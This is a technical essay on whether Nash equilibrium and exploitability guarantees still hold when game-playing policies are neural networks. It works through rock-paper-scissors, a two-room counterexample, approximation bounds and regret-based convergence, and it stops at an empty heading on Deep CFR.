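# Whether an equilibrium guarantee survives function approximation: approximate equilibria and exploitability in learned policies

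## What does an equilibrium promise, and what does a neural network change?

In game theory, a game is any situation in which several players choose actions and each player's payoff depends on what all of them do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one per player, at which no player can increase its own payoff by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one. To compute an equilibrium of a card game, researchers long used a table that held a probability for every action in every situation. Over the past decade, many have replaced the table with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in which the network plays many games and an algorithm adjusts it towards the actions that led to high payoffs.

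Most of the training algorithms built for this purpose descend from older ones that were proved to converge to equilibrium, but those proofs apply to the tabular case. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) lists autonomous vehicles, network security and the red teaming of language models (attacking them to find their faults) among the uses of such algorithms. So it matters beyond card games whether a trained network still has the property that makes an equilibrium worth computing.

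### The definitions, on one small game

Number the players 1 to $n$. A policy $\pi_i$ gives player $i$'s probability of each action in each situation that the player can tell apart from the others. (In poker a situation includes the player's own cards and the betting so far, but not the opponent's cards. The technical name is an information state or information set.) A profile $\pi$ is one policy for each player, $\pi_{-i}$ stands for everyone's policies except player $i$'s, and $u_i(\pi)$ is player $i$'s expected payoff. If player $i$ alone switches to another policy $\pi_i'$, that switch is a deviation. A best response is a policy that earns player $i$ the most against the fixed $\pi_{-i}$, and the gain from switching to it is

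$$\Delta_i(\pi)=\max_{\pi_i'}u_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-u_i(\pi).$$

$\Delta_i(\pi)$ is never negative, because player $i$ can keep the current policy and gain 0. A profile $\pi$ is a Nash equilibrium if $\Delta_i(\pi)=0$ for every player, and an ε-equilibrium if $\Delta_i(\pi)\le\varepsilon$ for every player, where ε is in the game's payoff units.

Take rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Its only equilibrium has both players choosing each action with probability 1/3. Suppose that both instead play rock with probability 0.4, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.3, which is roughly what one might get from training that came close and stopped. Each player earns 0 on average, since the two are identical. Against this policy,

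- rock earns 0.3 − 0.3 = 0,
- paper earns 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1,
- scissors earns 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1.

A mixture of actions earns the weighted average of these numbers, so no strategy does better than always playing paper. The most each player can gain by deviating is 0.1, so the profile is a 0.1-equilibrium.

NashConv summarizes a profile in one number by adding the players' gains, $\sum_i\Delta_i(\pi)$, which here gives 0.2. Exploitability is usually NashConv divided by the number of players, here 0.1, and Fan and Farina (2026) use this definition in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) instead uses "exploitability" for the undivided sum, so the same profile would have exploitability 0.2. It counts a profile as an ε-equilibrium only if that sum is at most ε. One player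 may hold the entire gain, so, as Fan and Farina point out, an average gain of ε in an $n$-player game guarantees only that no player gains more than $n\varepsilon$. An average exploitability of 0.1 in a two-player game therefore guarantees only a 0.2-equilibrium.

### What the promise is worth

Taken literally, the definition is not much of a safety guarantee. It limits what a player gains by changing its own policy, and a player who worries about safety wants to know what happens when somebody else changes theirs. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, these come to the same thing. The reason is von Neumann's minimax theorem:

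$$\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2}u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\min_{\pi_2}\max_{\pi_1}u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)=v.$$

The left side is the highest average payoff that player 1 can guarantee against an opponent who knows its policy. The middle is the lowest limit that player 2 can put on player 1's average payoff. They are equal, and the common number $v$ is the value of the game to player 1 (and $-v$ is the value to player 2). A profile is an equilibrium exactly when player 1's policy guarantees it at least $v$ and player 2's policy holds player 1 to at most $v$. So an equilibrium policy earns at least its player's value of the game, on average, against any opponent, even one with a copy of the policy and unlimited time to study it. This is true whichever equilibrium the policy came from. *Student of Games* (2021), a paper on a single learning algorithm for several board and card games, notes that player 1's policy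 from one equilibrium and player 2's from another also form an equilibrium, and calls the property "perfect defence".

This is why exploitability makes sense for a single policy in such games, without any mention of the other player's. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, define it as the shortfall from the value against the worst opponent:

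$$\mathrm{expl}(\pi_1)=v-\min_{\pi_2}u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2).$$

Rock-paper-scissors has value 0, the worst opponent for (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) always plays paper, and the exploitability is 0.1.

An ε-equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than ε by deviating, keeps most of this guarantee. Player 1 could switch to a policy that secures $v$, so it must already earn at least $v-\varepsilon$. Player 2 can lower that by at most another ε by deviating, so player 1's policy earns at least $v-2\varepsilon$ against any opponent. Some games reach this bound. Suppose player 1 has a safe action that always pays 1 and a risky one that pays 0 or −1, whichever player 2 picks. The value is 1. If player 1 takes the risky action and player 2 picks 0, each could gain exactly 1 by deviating, so ε is 1. The risky action can pay as little as −1, which is 2 below the value. (In the rock-paper-scissors profile, the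 loss happens to be only ε.) *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) avoids the factor of 2 by defining an ε-equilibrium by the shortfall from the value, so readers need to check which definition a paper uses to work out the floor.

Even when an equilibrium guarantee holds exactly, the value it secures may be poor. In 3×3 Dark Hex, a board game with hidden moves, Rudolph and colleagues give a value of 1.00 to the player who moves first, so the second player's equilibrium policy guarantees nothing better than a loss. They address this by having each policy play each side half the time, so zero exploitability means that no opponent can do better than tie on average. An equilibrium policy also may not win as much as possible. In rock-paper-scissors, the uniform policy earns an average of 0 against an opponent who always plays rock, while paper would earn 1. In Leduc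 poker, a simplified form of poker with six cards, Timbers and colleagues found that a policy very close to equilibrium beat a weak trained agent but won only about 30% as much as a best response would have.

Outside two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a player at least the equilibrium payoff against any opponent. In the game Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to attend the same concert but disagree about which. Both going to Bach is an equilibrium, and so is both going to Stravinsky. If each player follows its part of a different equilibrium, both get nothing.

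### From a table to a network

*Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) pushed the tabular approach about as far as anyone has, with the two-player, fixed-bet form of Texas hold'em. Merging equivalent situations still left $1.38\times10^{13}$ of them. The solution and the algorithm's running totals would have taken 262 terabytes to store, but compression reduced this to about 11. The computation ran for 68.5 days on 200 machines. The no-limit form, in which players choose the size of their bets, has around $10^{160}$ decision points, too many to store in a table even with compression.

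Function approximation stores a formula with adjustable parameters instead of the probabilities themselves, and computes the probabilities when they are needed. For a network policy, $\pi_i(a\mid o;\theta_i)$ is the probability that player $i$ takes action $a$ given what the player has observed, $o$, where $\theta_i$ is the network's weights. The networks can be simple. *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent* (2019) uses a few fully connected layers to turn a string of 11 to 52 bits, which encodes the player's information and the history of the game, into one number per action. A softmax function then turns the numbers for the legal actions into probabilities.

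The definition of equilibrium does not depend on how a policy is stored. A network's outputs across every situation in the game form an ordinary policy, with an ordinary exploitability. If that exploitability is 0, the policy has the full floor described above. For games of moderate size, exploitability can be computed exactly. Rudolph and colleagues did this for trained networks in five games with roughly 6 to 27 million information states each, at 30 to 90 seconds per computation.

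A neural network changes which policies a player can use and the grounds for believing that training reached a good one. A network normally has far fewer weights than the game has situations, so it cannot express some policies, and the equilibria may be among them. For this reason, Bowling and Veloso (2004), in *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents*, treat parameterised policies as a limitation on a player, like broken motors or poor sensors. Under such limitations, an equilibrium among the remaining policies may not exist.

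The network's weights are also shared across situations, so an adjustment that improves play in one situation alters it in others, whereas each entry in a table can change independently. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the standard algorithm for solving poker-like games with a table, relies on that independence. For each situation, it separately records how much better each action would have done, and its convergence proof adds up these records. Deep CFR uses networks to estimate those quantities. *BluffJAX* (2026) reports that, in a test with 100 iterations, Deep CFR came near convergence in Kuhn poker, which has 12 information sets, but struggled in Leduc poker, which has 288. The paper suggests function approximation errors as a possible cause but doesn't isolate them, and one benchmark run is weak evidence. Still, Leduc poker is a tiny game that tabular CFR handles easily.

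The last, practical difficulty is that exploitability usually can't be computed exactly in the games that need a network. People use networks when a game is too large for a table, and finding an exact best response normally requires going through the whole game.

### Three gaps

It helps to have separate names for three quantities that papers tend to run together. The full gap of a profile is the largest gain from any deviation at all:

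$$G(\pi)=\max_i\Delta_i(\pi).$$

The in-class gap allows only deviations from some stated class $C$, for instance the policies that one network architecture can represent. With $C_i$ for player $i$'s part of the class,

$$G_C(\pi)=\max_i\max_{\pi_i'\in C_i}\big[u_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-u_i(\pi)\big].$$

The found gap is the largest gain that an actual search achieved. The search might be a person trying things, or an exploiter, meaning an agent that somebody trains or builds to beat one fixed policy. Every deviation that the search tried belongs to the class it searched, and a maximum over fewer options can't be larger than a maximum over more. Hence, apart from sampling error,

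$$\text{found gap}\;\le\;\text{gap over the class searched}\;\le\;\text{full gap}.$$

The in-class gap has to be measured over the class that the exploiter searched, because otherwise the found gap can exceed it. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both players play (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) as before, and deviations can only be mixtures of rock, scissors and the current policy. Those three options earn 0, −0.1 and 0 respectively, so the in-class gap is 0 and the profile is an exact equilibrium within the class. Bowling and Veloso call this a restricted equilibrium. An exploiter that searches a wider class and tries paper finds a gap of 0.1, which is larger than the in-class gap.

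A policy with an in-class gap of 0 can have a full gap much larger than 0.1. Bowling and Veloso give the example of a rock-paper-scissors player who must play paper exactly half the time against an unrestricted opponent. Solving this game by hand gives equilibrium probabilities for rock, paper and scissors of (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) for the restricted player and (0, 1/3, 2/3) for the opponent. Neither can improve by switching to another permitted strategy. The restricted player loses 1/6 per game on average, and would gain 1/2 per game by switching to rock if it could. That is a very large full gap on a payoff scale from −1 to 1, and a search confined to the permitted policies would never find it.

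The gap that a search finds can be smaller than the full gap because the search never tried the right deviation. An exploiter that tries only scissors against (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) gets −0.1. Trained exploiters can also miss part of the gap. Timbers and colleagues tested a neural network exploiter against a uniformly random player in Leduc poker, and it found 4.07 of an exact NashConv of 4.74.

The search may also try the right deviation but play too few games to detect its edge. Playing paper against (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) has an average payoff of 0.1 per game, with a standard deviation of about 0.83. After $N$ games the standard error of the average is $0.83/\sqrt N$, so $N$ has to be about 280 for an edge of 0.1 to equal two standard errors. Even then, the observed average falls below two standard errors half the time. The number of games grows with the inverse square of the edge, so an edge of 0.01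 takes about 27,000. Bowling and colleagues used this arithmetic to set their standard for a solved game. They calculated that a perfect adversary playing 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years could not reliably detect an edge below about a thousandth of a big blind (the unit of stakes) per game. Their policy has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths, which they found by computing the full gap because a lifetime of play would not have revealed it.

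Sampling error can also raise the estimate, which is why the inequality needs its proviso. Suppose an exploiter tries twenty policies against the true equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, plays 280 separate games with each, and reports the best average. The full gap is 0, but the reported value will be about 0.09 on average because it is the highest of twenty noisy numbers. Testing the winning policy in fresh games would reveal this error. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the exploiter's highest smoothed return during training as an approximation to exploitability in its experiments with network policies. That figure is subject to both errors, since a weak exploiter lowers it and choosing the highest value raises it.

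A paper that calls a trained profile "an equilibrium" might be making any of three claims. "No profitable deviation exists" means that the full gap is 0, which in a two-player zero-sum game guarantees each player at least the value of the game. "None exists in this class" guarantees a minimum payoff only against opponents from the class. That minimum is whatever the profile currently yields, which may be below the value of the game (it is −1/6 for the player forced to play paper half the time). "None was found with this effort" does not by itself put an upper limit on the gap, and its strength as evidence depends on the effort. If both players use (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the first claim is false, the second is true if the class leaves out paper, and the third would be true for most exploiters that stopped after fifty games of paper.

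## Does an equilibrium still exist when players can choose only network policies?

Nash's existence theorem assumes that players can choose any probabilities for their actions, so it doesn't directly apply to players limited to the policies of one network architecture. Bowling and Veloso worked out how much of the theorem still holds when players' policies are restricted.

As before, $C_i$ is the set of policies player $i$ may use, and a restricted equilibrium is a profile of permitted policies whose in-class gap is 0. Pattathil, Zhang and Ozdaglar (2022) call this an in-class Nash equilibrium in *Symmetric (Optimistic) Natural Policy Gradient for Multi-agent Learning with Parameter Convergence*. They call a profile of permitted policies an ε-in-class equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε by switching to another permitted policy.

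Bowling and Veloso also require each $C_i$ to be compact, which here means that if permitted policies come arbitrarily close to some policy, that policy is permitted too. An ordinary softmax network violates this requirement, because with finite weights it gives every action a positive probability. If one action is strictly best, the player can always do slightly better by pushing that action's probability closer to 1, so the player has no best response. Capping the size of the weights makes the class compact, but it also gives every action a small minimum probability.

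An equilibrium may not exist even when the policy class is compact. Suppose both players of rock-paper-scissors must choose one action and always play it. In each of the nine possible profiles, at least one player would do better by switching. A network that always takes its highest-scoring action is limited in the same way. Standard Q-learning is too, because it learns a value for each action and takes the one with the highest value. Bowling and Veloso conclude that in many games, Q-learners cannot converge when they play each other.

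A restricted equilibrium exists if the permitted policies include a Nash equilibrium of the full game, since removing options can't create a profitable deviation. One can also exist when the permitted policies don't include a full-game equilibrium. For example, if a rock-paper-scissors player must play paper half the time, the restricted game still has an equilibrium, even though that player can't play each move one third of the time, as the full game's equilibrium requires.

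The class in that example is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of any two of its policies. Bowling and Veloso prove that convexity is enough for a restricted equilibrium to exist in any matrix game, where each player acts once and all act simultaneously. With the other players' policies fixed, a player's payoff in such a game is a weighted average of the payoffs of its actions. So if two permitted policies are both best responses, so is any weighted average of them. Each set of best responses is therefore convex, as required by Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which the standard existence proof uses.

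### A convex class without an equilibrium

Convexity is no longer enough to guarantee an equilibrium when a game has several stages, as a small counterexample from Bowling and Veloso shows. The payoffs below are illustrative but keep the structure of the original game.

Two players start in a hall. Player 2 chooses L or R, which takes both players to the left or right room. Bowling and Veloso add a small chance of ending up in the other room, but this doesn't affect the argument. In the room, player 1 chooses U or D while player 2 again chooses L or R. Player 2 pays player 1 the amount in this table, and both return to the hall for another round.

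| Player 1's action | Left room, player 2 plays L | Left room, player 2 plays R | Right room, player 2 plays L | Right room, player 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Player 2 loses 1 whenever its action doesn't match the room. If it does match, player 2 loses nothing when player 1 plays D in the left room or U in the right one.

Without restrictions, Player 1 plays U in the left room and D in the right room, and receives 1 every round.

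Now suppose that each player must use the same probabilities everywhere, as it would if it couldn't tell the hall and the two rooms apart. Player 1 plays U with probability $p$ and player 2 plays L with probability $q$. This class is convex, because averaging two policies that are the same everywhere gives another policy that is the same everywhere. Player 1's expected payoff per round is

$$u(p,q)=q\,[\,qp+(1-q)\,]+(1-q)\,[\,q+(1-q)(1-p)\,]=1-p+2pq-q^2.$$

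For a fixed $p$, this is concave in $q$, so its lowest points are at the ends. Player 2 wants it low and should therefore never randomise. If it did, its choices in the hall and the room would be separate draws and would sometimes differ. Player 2's expected loss is $p$ if it plays L everywhere and $1-p$ if it plays R everywhere, so it should play L when $p$ is below 1/2 and R when $p$ is above 1/2. At exactly 1/2, L and R are equally good, and any mixture of them is worse.

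So in an equilibrium player 2 would have to play L everywhere or R everywhere. Against L everywhere, player 1's best response is U, and player 2 then prefers R. Against R everywhere, player 1's best response is D, and player 2 then prefers L. The game therefore has no restricted equilibrium.

The restricted game has no $\epsilon$-equilibrium for $\epsilon < 1/8$ either. Player 1 can guarantee itself at most 1/2, by setting $p=1/2$. The lowest limit player 2 can put on player 1's payoff is 3/4, by setting $q=1/2$. In any permitted profile, the players' gains from their best permitted deviations total at least the difference, 1/4, so one of them can gain at least 1/8. The restricted game also has no single value from which to measure a policy's exploitability. Each player still has a policy with the best worst case, as Bowling and Veloso point out, but these policies do not form an equilibrium.

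Player 2 could fix this by tossing a coin once at the start, then playing L everywhere after heads and R everywhere after tails. Its actions then always match the room, and its average loss is $\tfrac12 p+\tfrac12(1-p)=\tfrac12$ whatever $p$ is. If player 1 sets $p=1/2$, neither player can gain by deviating. Drawing one whole policy for the game is different from averaging the action probabilities in every situation, and the difference matters again below.

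### Why shared weights cause trouble

Bowling and Veloso do find a condition that guarantees an equilibrium in games with many states, if later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The condition, which they call statewise convexity, requires that a player allowed to use two policies also be allowed to mix them with different weights in different states, for example by following one in the left room and the other in the right room. The player can then improve its choice in one state without changing its choices in the others. Some permitted policy is therefore best from every state, any average of two such policies is equally good, and the fixed-point argument holds. The two-room game fails the condition because it permits "L everywhere" and "R everywhere" but not "L in the left room, R in the right room".

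A table with a separate entry for every situation is statewise convex. Bowling and Veloso's practical example is a group of robots that choose freely only at hallway intersections and follow fixed behaviour in between. They think most simplifications that make learning feasible in large games, including parameterised policies, lack this property. When there are far fewer parameters than states, either the policy is fixed in most states or changing the parameters affects many states together.

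The set of policies a network can represent usually isn't even convex in the ordinary sense. For example, a policy with a single weight $\theta$ might play U with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta x})$, where the input $x$ is 1 in one situation and 2 in another. At $\theta=0$ both probabilities are 0.50, and at $\theta=1$ they are 0.73 and 0.88. Averaging the two policies gives probabilities of about 0.62 and 0.69. Getting 0.62 on input 1 requires $\theta\approx0.47$, but getting 0.69 on input 2 requires $\theta\approx0.40$, so no single weight produces both.

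Pattathil and colleagues avoid the problem by restricting the features that their policies may use. In a matrix game with $n$ actions, each policy applies a softmax to scores that are linear in $d$ parameters. Their assumption about the features in effect gives each of $d$ actions its own free score and all the others equal probability. Such a policy is a table with the less important actions lumped together, which is much simpler than a deep network. The class of these policies is convex, and they prove that an in-class equilibrium exists when the payoffs include a small bonus for randomness. They acknowledge that the assumption is restrictive and that an equilibrium might not exist without it.

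These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a particular game played with networks can violate them and still have an equilibrium. Bowling and Veloso also show that ordinary convexity is enough if the players' actions don't affect which state comes next. If all players receive the same payoff, even convexity is unnecessary, because a compact class must contain a profile that maximises the shared payoff, and no player can gain by leaving it. But in a competitive game with many stages and a generic network architecture, an exact in-class equilibrium may not exist, so its existence has to be proved.

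### What larger networks can guarantee

A class of network policies contains an approximate equilibrium of the full game if it is rich enough to imitate the full game's policies. Gupta and Yang (2018), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Observer Design in Autonomous Systems under Cyber Attacks*, prove a version of this for a zero-sum game between an attacker who corrupts sensor readings and an observer who tries to recover the true state. They assume that the full game has an equilibrium and that, for every policy of either player, there is a network policy whose payoff against every opponent is within ε of the original policy's payoff.

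Write $u$ for player 1's payoff and $(\pi_1^*,\pi_2^*)$ for an equilibrium of the full game, and let $\hat\pi_1$ and $\hat\pi_2$ be the networks that imitate its two policies. If player 1 deviates from $\hat\pi_1$ to any policy $\pi_1$ at all, it earns

$$u(\pi_1,\hat\pi_2)\le u(\pi_1,\pi_2^*)+\varepsilon\le u(\pi_1^*,\pi_2^*)+\varepsilon.$$

The first step replaces $\hat\pi_2$ by the policy that it imitates, and the second uses the fact that $\pi_1^*$ is a best response to $\pi_2^*$. If player 1 stays with its network, it earns

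$$u(\hat\pi_1,\hat\pi_2)\ge u(\hat\pi_1,\pi_2^*)-\varepsilon\ge u(\pi_1^*,\pi_2^*)-2\varepsilon.$$

So player 1 gains at most $3\varepsilon$ by deviating. The same argument works for player 2, so the pair of networks is a $3\varepsilon$-equilibrium against all deviations, including those that no network in the class can represent.

The bound can be tightened in a zero-sum game, because $\pi_1^*$ earns at least the value $v$ against every opponent, including $\hat\pi_2$. Hence $u(\hat\pi_1,\hat\pi_2)\ge u(\pi_1^*,\hat\pi_2)-\varepsilon\ge v-\varepsilon$, which reduces the largest possible gain to $2\varepsilon$. The network $\hat\pi_1$ also earns at least $v-\varepsilon$ against any opponent. The proof requires the networks to imitate only the two equilibrium policies.

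The assumption is hard to satisfy because it must hold against every opponent. A network that plays badly in a few rare situations may lose almost nothing against typical opponents, but an opponent who steers the game into those situations can make the loss large. In the two-room game, the unrestricted policy "U in the left room, D in the right room" earns 1 against everyone. A player with one $p$ for both rooms earns $p$ against L everywhere and $1-p$ against R everywhere, so it falls at least 1/2 short of that against one of them. With ε = 1/2 the bound is 1.5, which is useless when payoffs range from 0 to 1. A network big enough to copy the whole table would satisfy the assumption but defeat the purpose of using a network.

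In *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2021) instead compare networks with smaller networks. They wanted to explain why it makes sense to train a single pair of networks against each other when the payoff is neither convex nor concave in the weights. People train image generators this way, against classifiers that try to detect their output. The argument relies on the payoff having a structure that can be much simpler as a function of what the networks represent. If a network represents a probability distribution over complete strategies, mixing two distributions mixes their payoffs in the same proportion.

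They first let each player use any weighted mixture of the policies that small networks represent. The coin toss in the two-room game is one such mixture. These mixtures form a convex set, and a classical minimax theorem shows that the game has a value. But an equilibrium may need many networks, and a player would have to draw one at random for each game.

They then show that a finite mixture is enough for an approximate equilibrium with error $\varepsilon$, and they bound the number of networks in it. The bound grows roughly as the number of parameters per network divided by $\varepsilon^2$. One would expect this form from random sampling, since the average of $K$ random draws typically has an error proportional to $1/\sqrt K$, so halving the error takes four times as many draws. More parameters mean more possible opponents for the sample to be accurate against.

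Finally, they combine the small networks in the mixture into one larger network. It can take a random number as input and run a different small network for each part of the number's range. Its size grows in proportion to the number of small networks. If a player's network represents a function instead of a distribution, as the classifier does, the larger network averages the small networks' outputs.

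The result is that a pair of large networks exists in which neither player can lose more than about ε to a *smaller* network. (There is another error term that shrinks as the permitted weights grow.) If the large networks have $p$ parameters with sizes up to $R$, the theorem covers opponents with about

$$C\,\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{p}{\log(R\sqrt p/\varepsilon)}}$$

parameters, where $C$ is a constant. To get a feeling for this, take $C=1$, $R=10$ and ε = 0.1. A network with a million parameters is then safe against opponents with about 30 parameters. Safety against opponents with 1,000 parameters takes about 1.5 billion. Gidel and colleagues note that the bound is vacuous if $\varepsilon\sqrt p$ is below 1. It is a worst-case bound, and real networks may do much better, but it gives no protection against an exploiter of the same size as the policy under attack. The profile need not even be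 a restricted equilibrium for its own architecture.

The theorem is also narrower than its title might suggest. For networks that represent distributions, it requires ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise) and a one-dimensional random input. Gidel and colleagues expect the result to extend to other units, but consider extending it to more input dimensions very challenging. They say their basic assumption about payoffs holds for reinforcement learning with network policies, including in StarCraft II. This is true if mixing two policies means drawing one of them for the whole game, but not if it means averaging their action probabilities in each situation, as the two-room game shows. A network that draws fresh randomness for every action can't generally reproduce the coin toss. To do so, a network needs a random input that stays the same throughout the game,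 or a memory of its earlier choices.

Gidel and colleagues tested the idea on a smoothed version of Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players divide their armies among battlefields. They trained one pair of small networks with a 16-dimensional random input, a setup the theorem does not cover. They then sampled 5,000 allocations from a network and used gradient ascent to search for the best reply to them. The gain from that reply, averaged over 40 runs, fell as training went on. This result is encouraging, but the game had only three battlefields, and the search may have missed replies with larger gains.

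Neither theorem provides a way to find the networks. The $3\varepsilon$ argument starts from an equilibrium of the full game and approximates it with networks, but someone who already had that equilibrium would have little need to train a network. Gupta and Yang warn that their training procedure, in which the attacker and observer learn against each other, may not converge, because the payoff doesn't have the required shape as a function of the weights.

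### From the in-class gap to the full gap

Even if training finds a profile with a small in-class gap, a player might still gain by switching to a policy outside the class. Zhang, Bai and Jiang (2023) consider this problem in *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation*, where the learner has only a fixed dataset of past play. Their main guarantees are about the in-class gap, which they consider reasonable if all players have limited representational power. Their general bound compares the learned profile with any other profile in the class, so it doesn't assume that an in-class equilibrium exists. If every profile in the class has a large in-class gap, the bound is also large.

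To get from there to the full gap, they add an assumption that they call strategy completeness. Each player's best permitted response must earn within $\varepsilon_\Pi$ of its best response of any kind:

$$\max_{\pi_i'\in C_i}u_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})\ \ge\ \max_{\pi_i'}u_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-\varepsilon_\Pi.$$

Subtracting the current payoff $u_i(\pi)$ from both sides and taking the largest gain over the players gives

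$$\text{full gap}\ \le\ \text{in-class gap}+\varepsilon_\Pi.$$

The mathematics is trivial, and the only difficulty is knowing $\varepsilon_\Pi$. For the rock-paper-scissors player who must play paper half the time, the in-class gap at the restricted equilibrium is 0 but the full gap is 1/2, so the entire gap comes from $\varepsilon_\Pi$, which must be at least 1/2.

If the class contains every deterministic policy, $\varepsilon_\Pi$ is 0, because a finite game always has a deterministic best response to fixed opponents, at least if players remember what they have seen and done. A full table meets this condition, as does a network large enough to represent every deterministic policy exactly. Gupta and Yang's assumption is that, for every policy, some network comes within ε of it against every opponent. Some network then comes within ε of the best response, so $\varepsilon_\Pi$ is at most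 ε. But someone would have to prove that the assumption holds for the architecture and game in question, and for a large game this is about as hard as the original problem.

In a game small enough to compute an exact best response, strategy completeness can be checked directly by comparing the best unrestricted response to the trained profile with the best permitted one. But computing the unrestricted response already gives the full gap, so the assumption is no longer needed. In larger games, researchers can usually only hope that the architecture satisfies it.

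Evidence against the assumption that $\varepsilon_\Pi$ is small is easier to find. If an exploiter from outside the class gains 0.3 and the in-class gap is known to be at most 0.1, then $\varepsilon_\Pi$ is at least 0.2. This calculation still requires an upper bound on the in-class gap, and a failed search by networks of the same architecture doesn't establish one. If larger exploiters also fail, a small $\varepsilon_\Pi$ is somewhat more plausible, but they may have missed the same deviations.

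### Equilibria that hold only locally

Training algorithms typically change the weights in small steps that follow the slope of the payoff, so at best one might expect them to find a local equilibrium. In a local equilibrium, there is some distance $\delta>0$ such that no player can increase its payoff by changing only its own parameters by less than $\delta$.

With tabular policies in a matrix game, local and global equilibria are the same. If switching to another policy gains 1, moving 1% of the way towards it gains 0.01, so a small step is enough to improve the payoff. A network may not be able to represent the policy 1% of the way along, and changing its policy gradually within the class can mean going through worse policies first, so a local equilibrium may not be a global one.

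The two-room game shows how much a local equilibrium can miss. Suppose that player 1 has a cap on its weights and must give each action a probability of at least 0.1, while player 2 can still choose any $q$. Let player 1 play U with probability 0.9 and player 2 play L everywhere. Player 1 has no better permitted policy. With $p=0.9$, player 2's cost as a function of its one parameter is

$$c(q)=0.1+1.8q-q^2.$$

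At $q=1$, player 2's loss is 0.9. Lowering $q$ to 0.9 raises the loss to 0.91, and the loss drops below 0.9 only when $q$ is below 0.8. At $q=0$ it is 0.1. The profile is therefore a local equilibrium, but player 2 could gain 0.8 by switching to $q=0$, in a game whose payoffs range from 0 to 1. Gradient-based learning can converge to this profile. If the players start at $p=0.5$ and $q=0.8$ and follow their payoff gradients at equal speeds in small steps, $q$ rises to 1 and $p$ to 0.9, and both stay there.

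Strategy completeness does not help here, because the deviation that a local equilibrium misses is within the class. The assumption limits what a player could gain by leaving the class, but the bound also requires the in-class gap over all permitted deviations, including those far from the current policy.

Local equilibria may also fail to exist. Without the cap on player 1's weights, the natural candidate is U against L everywhere, where player 2's cost is 1. But player 2 can reduce its cost to $1-\delta^2$ by lowering $q$ from 1 to $1-\delta$, so even a small change helps. R everywhere fails for the same reason, and a mixture fails because player 2's cost is concave in $q$. An algorithm that uses only slopes could still stop at U against L, because the slope of player 2's cost is zero there, even though this is the worst choice of $q$ for player 2.

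Pattathil and colleagues report from earlier work that local solutions may not exist in general problems of this type, where one player minimises and the other maximises a payoff that is neither convex nor concave in their parameters. They also report that finding local solutions can be computationally intractable, citing a 2021 paper by Daskalakis and co-authors. They conclude that an efficient algorithm with a global convergence guarantee has to exploit some special structure of the problem.

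## Which convergence theorems survive the step from tables to networks?

Most convergence proofs for two-player zero-sum games avoid the trouble with weights as Gidel and colleagues do, by mixing whole policies. Weights hardly appear in these proofs, and the network enters only as a source of error.

### From low regret to equilibrium

Suppose two players play $T$ rounds, using policies $\pi_1^t$ and $\pi_2^t$ in round $t$, and let $u$ be player 1's expected payoff. Player 1's average regret is how much more it would have earned per round with the best single policy, chosen in hindsight:

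$$r_1=\max_{\pi_1'}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\big[u(\pi_1',\pi_2^t)-u(\pi_1^t,\pi_2^t)\big].$$

Player 2 wants $u$ to be low, so its average regret is

$$r_2=\max_{\pi_2'}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\big[u(\pi_1^t,\pi_2^t)-u(\pi_1^t,\pi_2')\big].$$

Let $\bar\pi_1$ be the policy that picks one of player 1's $T$ policies at random before the game starts and follows it to the end, and define $\bar\pi_2$ in the same way. What a fixed policy earned on average against $\pi_2^1,\dots,\pi_2^T$ is what it would expect to earn against $\bar\pi_2$. When we add the two regrets, the payoffs that the players actually received cancel:

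$$r_1+r_2=\max_{\pi_1'}u(\pi_1',\bar\pi_2)-\min_{\pi_2'}u(\bar\pi_1,\pi_2').$$

The right side is the NashConv of the average profile. So if each player's average regret is at most ε, neither player can gain more than 2ε by deviating from the average profile. If both average regrets shrink to zero, the average profile approaches equilibrium.

The result applies only to the average policy. Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors both play rock, then paper, then scissors. They tie every round, and neither would have scored better over the three rounds with a fixed action, which would have won once, lost once and tied once. Both players therefore have zero regret, and their average policies form the exact equilibrium. But the policy each player used in any single round would lose every game to an opponent who played the action that beats it.

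In each situation, CFR keeps a regret of this kind for every action. It plays the actions in proportion to their positive regrets, a rule called regret matching. The regret in each situation then grows no faster than $\sqrt T$, and the player's total regret is at most the sum of these regrets over all situations. Dividing by $T$ gives an average regret that falls like $1/\sqrt T$.

Now let a network estimate the regrets. It will be slightly wrong in every round, and the player will choose a slightly wrong policy. If each round's mistake can add a fixed amount to the total regret, $T$ rounds can add $T$ times that amount, and dividing by $T$ gives the fixed amount back. Suppose the sum of the two average regrets is at most

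$$\frac{10}{\sqrt T}+0.05.$$

After 10,000 rounds the bound on NashConv is 0.15, and after a million it is 0.06. The bound never drops below 0.05, however long training lasts. The true NashConv may be lower, since errors in different rounds can cancel, but the theorem now guarantees only a neighbourhood of an equilibrium, whose size depends on the 0.05.

### Deep CFR and its error term

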